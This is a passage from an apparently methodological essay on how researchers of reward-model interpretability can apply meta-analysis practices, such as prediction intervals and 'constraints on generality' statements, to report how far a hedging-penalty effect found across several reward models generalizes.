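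Deeks and colleagues warn against excluding studies because of their results, since researchers can nearly always find something unusual about an outlier. Leaving out DeBERTa is defensible if the researcher decided beforehand to study only recent reward models. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because three of the models come from Skywork and share a training procedure.

Deeks and colleagues advise that an average may be misleading when effects point in different directions. The length gaps in the same five models averaged −4.8 points, but four were negative and DeBERTa's was +34.2. Such reversals are rare in medicine, but reward models have already shown them for length and for refusals.

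Even someone who rejects exchangeability can use a prediction interval to describe how much the effect varies among the models studied, which Deeks and colleagues consider its more useful interpretation. Researchers can also test how well the interval predicts new effects, for example by calculating it without the Qwen-based models and checking whether the effects in those models fall inside it. Repeating this for each family of base models would provide direct evidence about generalization to a new base, though the test would be weak with few families.

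### Stating the constraints on generality

Most of this requires more reward models than a typical interpretability study has. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) propose an easier improvement, which is for every empirical paper in psychology to specify which populations its findings should apply to and why. They argue that readers will otherwise assume the broadest possible generalization.

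*Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* recommends that drug researchers use the statement to list the features of the participants, materials, procedure and context that they consider necessary for the effect, and those they consider irrelevant. It also recommends listing factors that might matter but that the study didn't vary.

For the hedging penalty, such a statement might read as follows. The effect should appear in reward models with scalar heads and Llama 3.1 or Qwen3 bases when they score answers to questions with known correct answers. Its direction shouldn't change with model size between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Nobody has tested whether it also appears in implicit reward models or in models that write out a judgment. A Llama-based reward model with a scalar head that favoured hedging would contradict this claim, whereas an implicit reward model that did so would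 provide evidence about an untested case.

Stating the limits of a result may not change how researchers describe it elsewhere in a paper. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* found that 335 of the medical articles it reviewed (63%) mentioned limits to the generalizability of their results. About half of those 335 still made claims that went beyond the people studied, and there was no evidence that they did so less often than the other articles. A paper about two Llama-based reward models should therefore also name them in its title or abstract, where more readers will notice.
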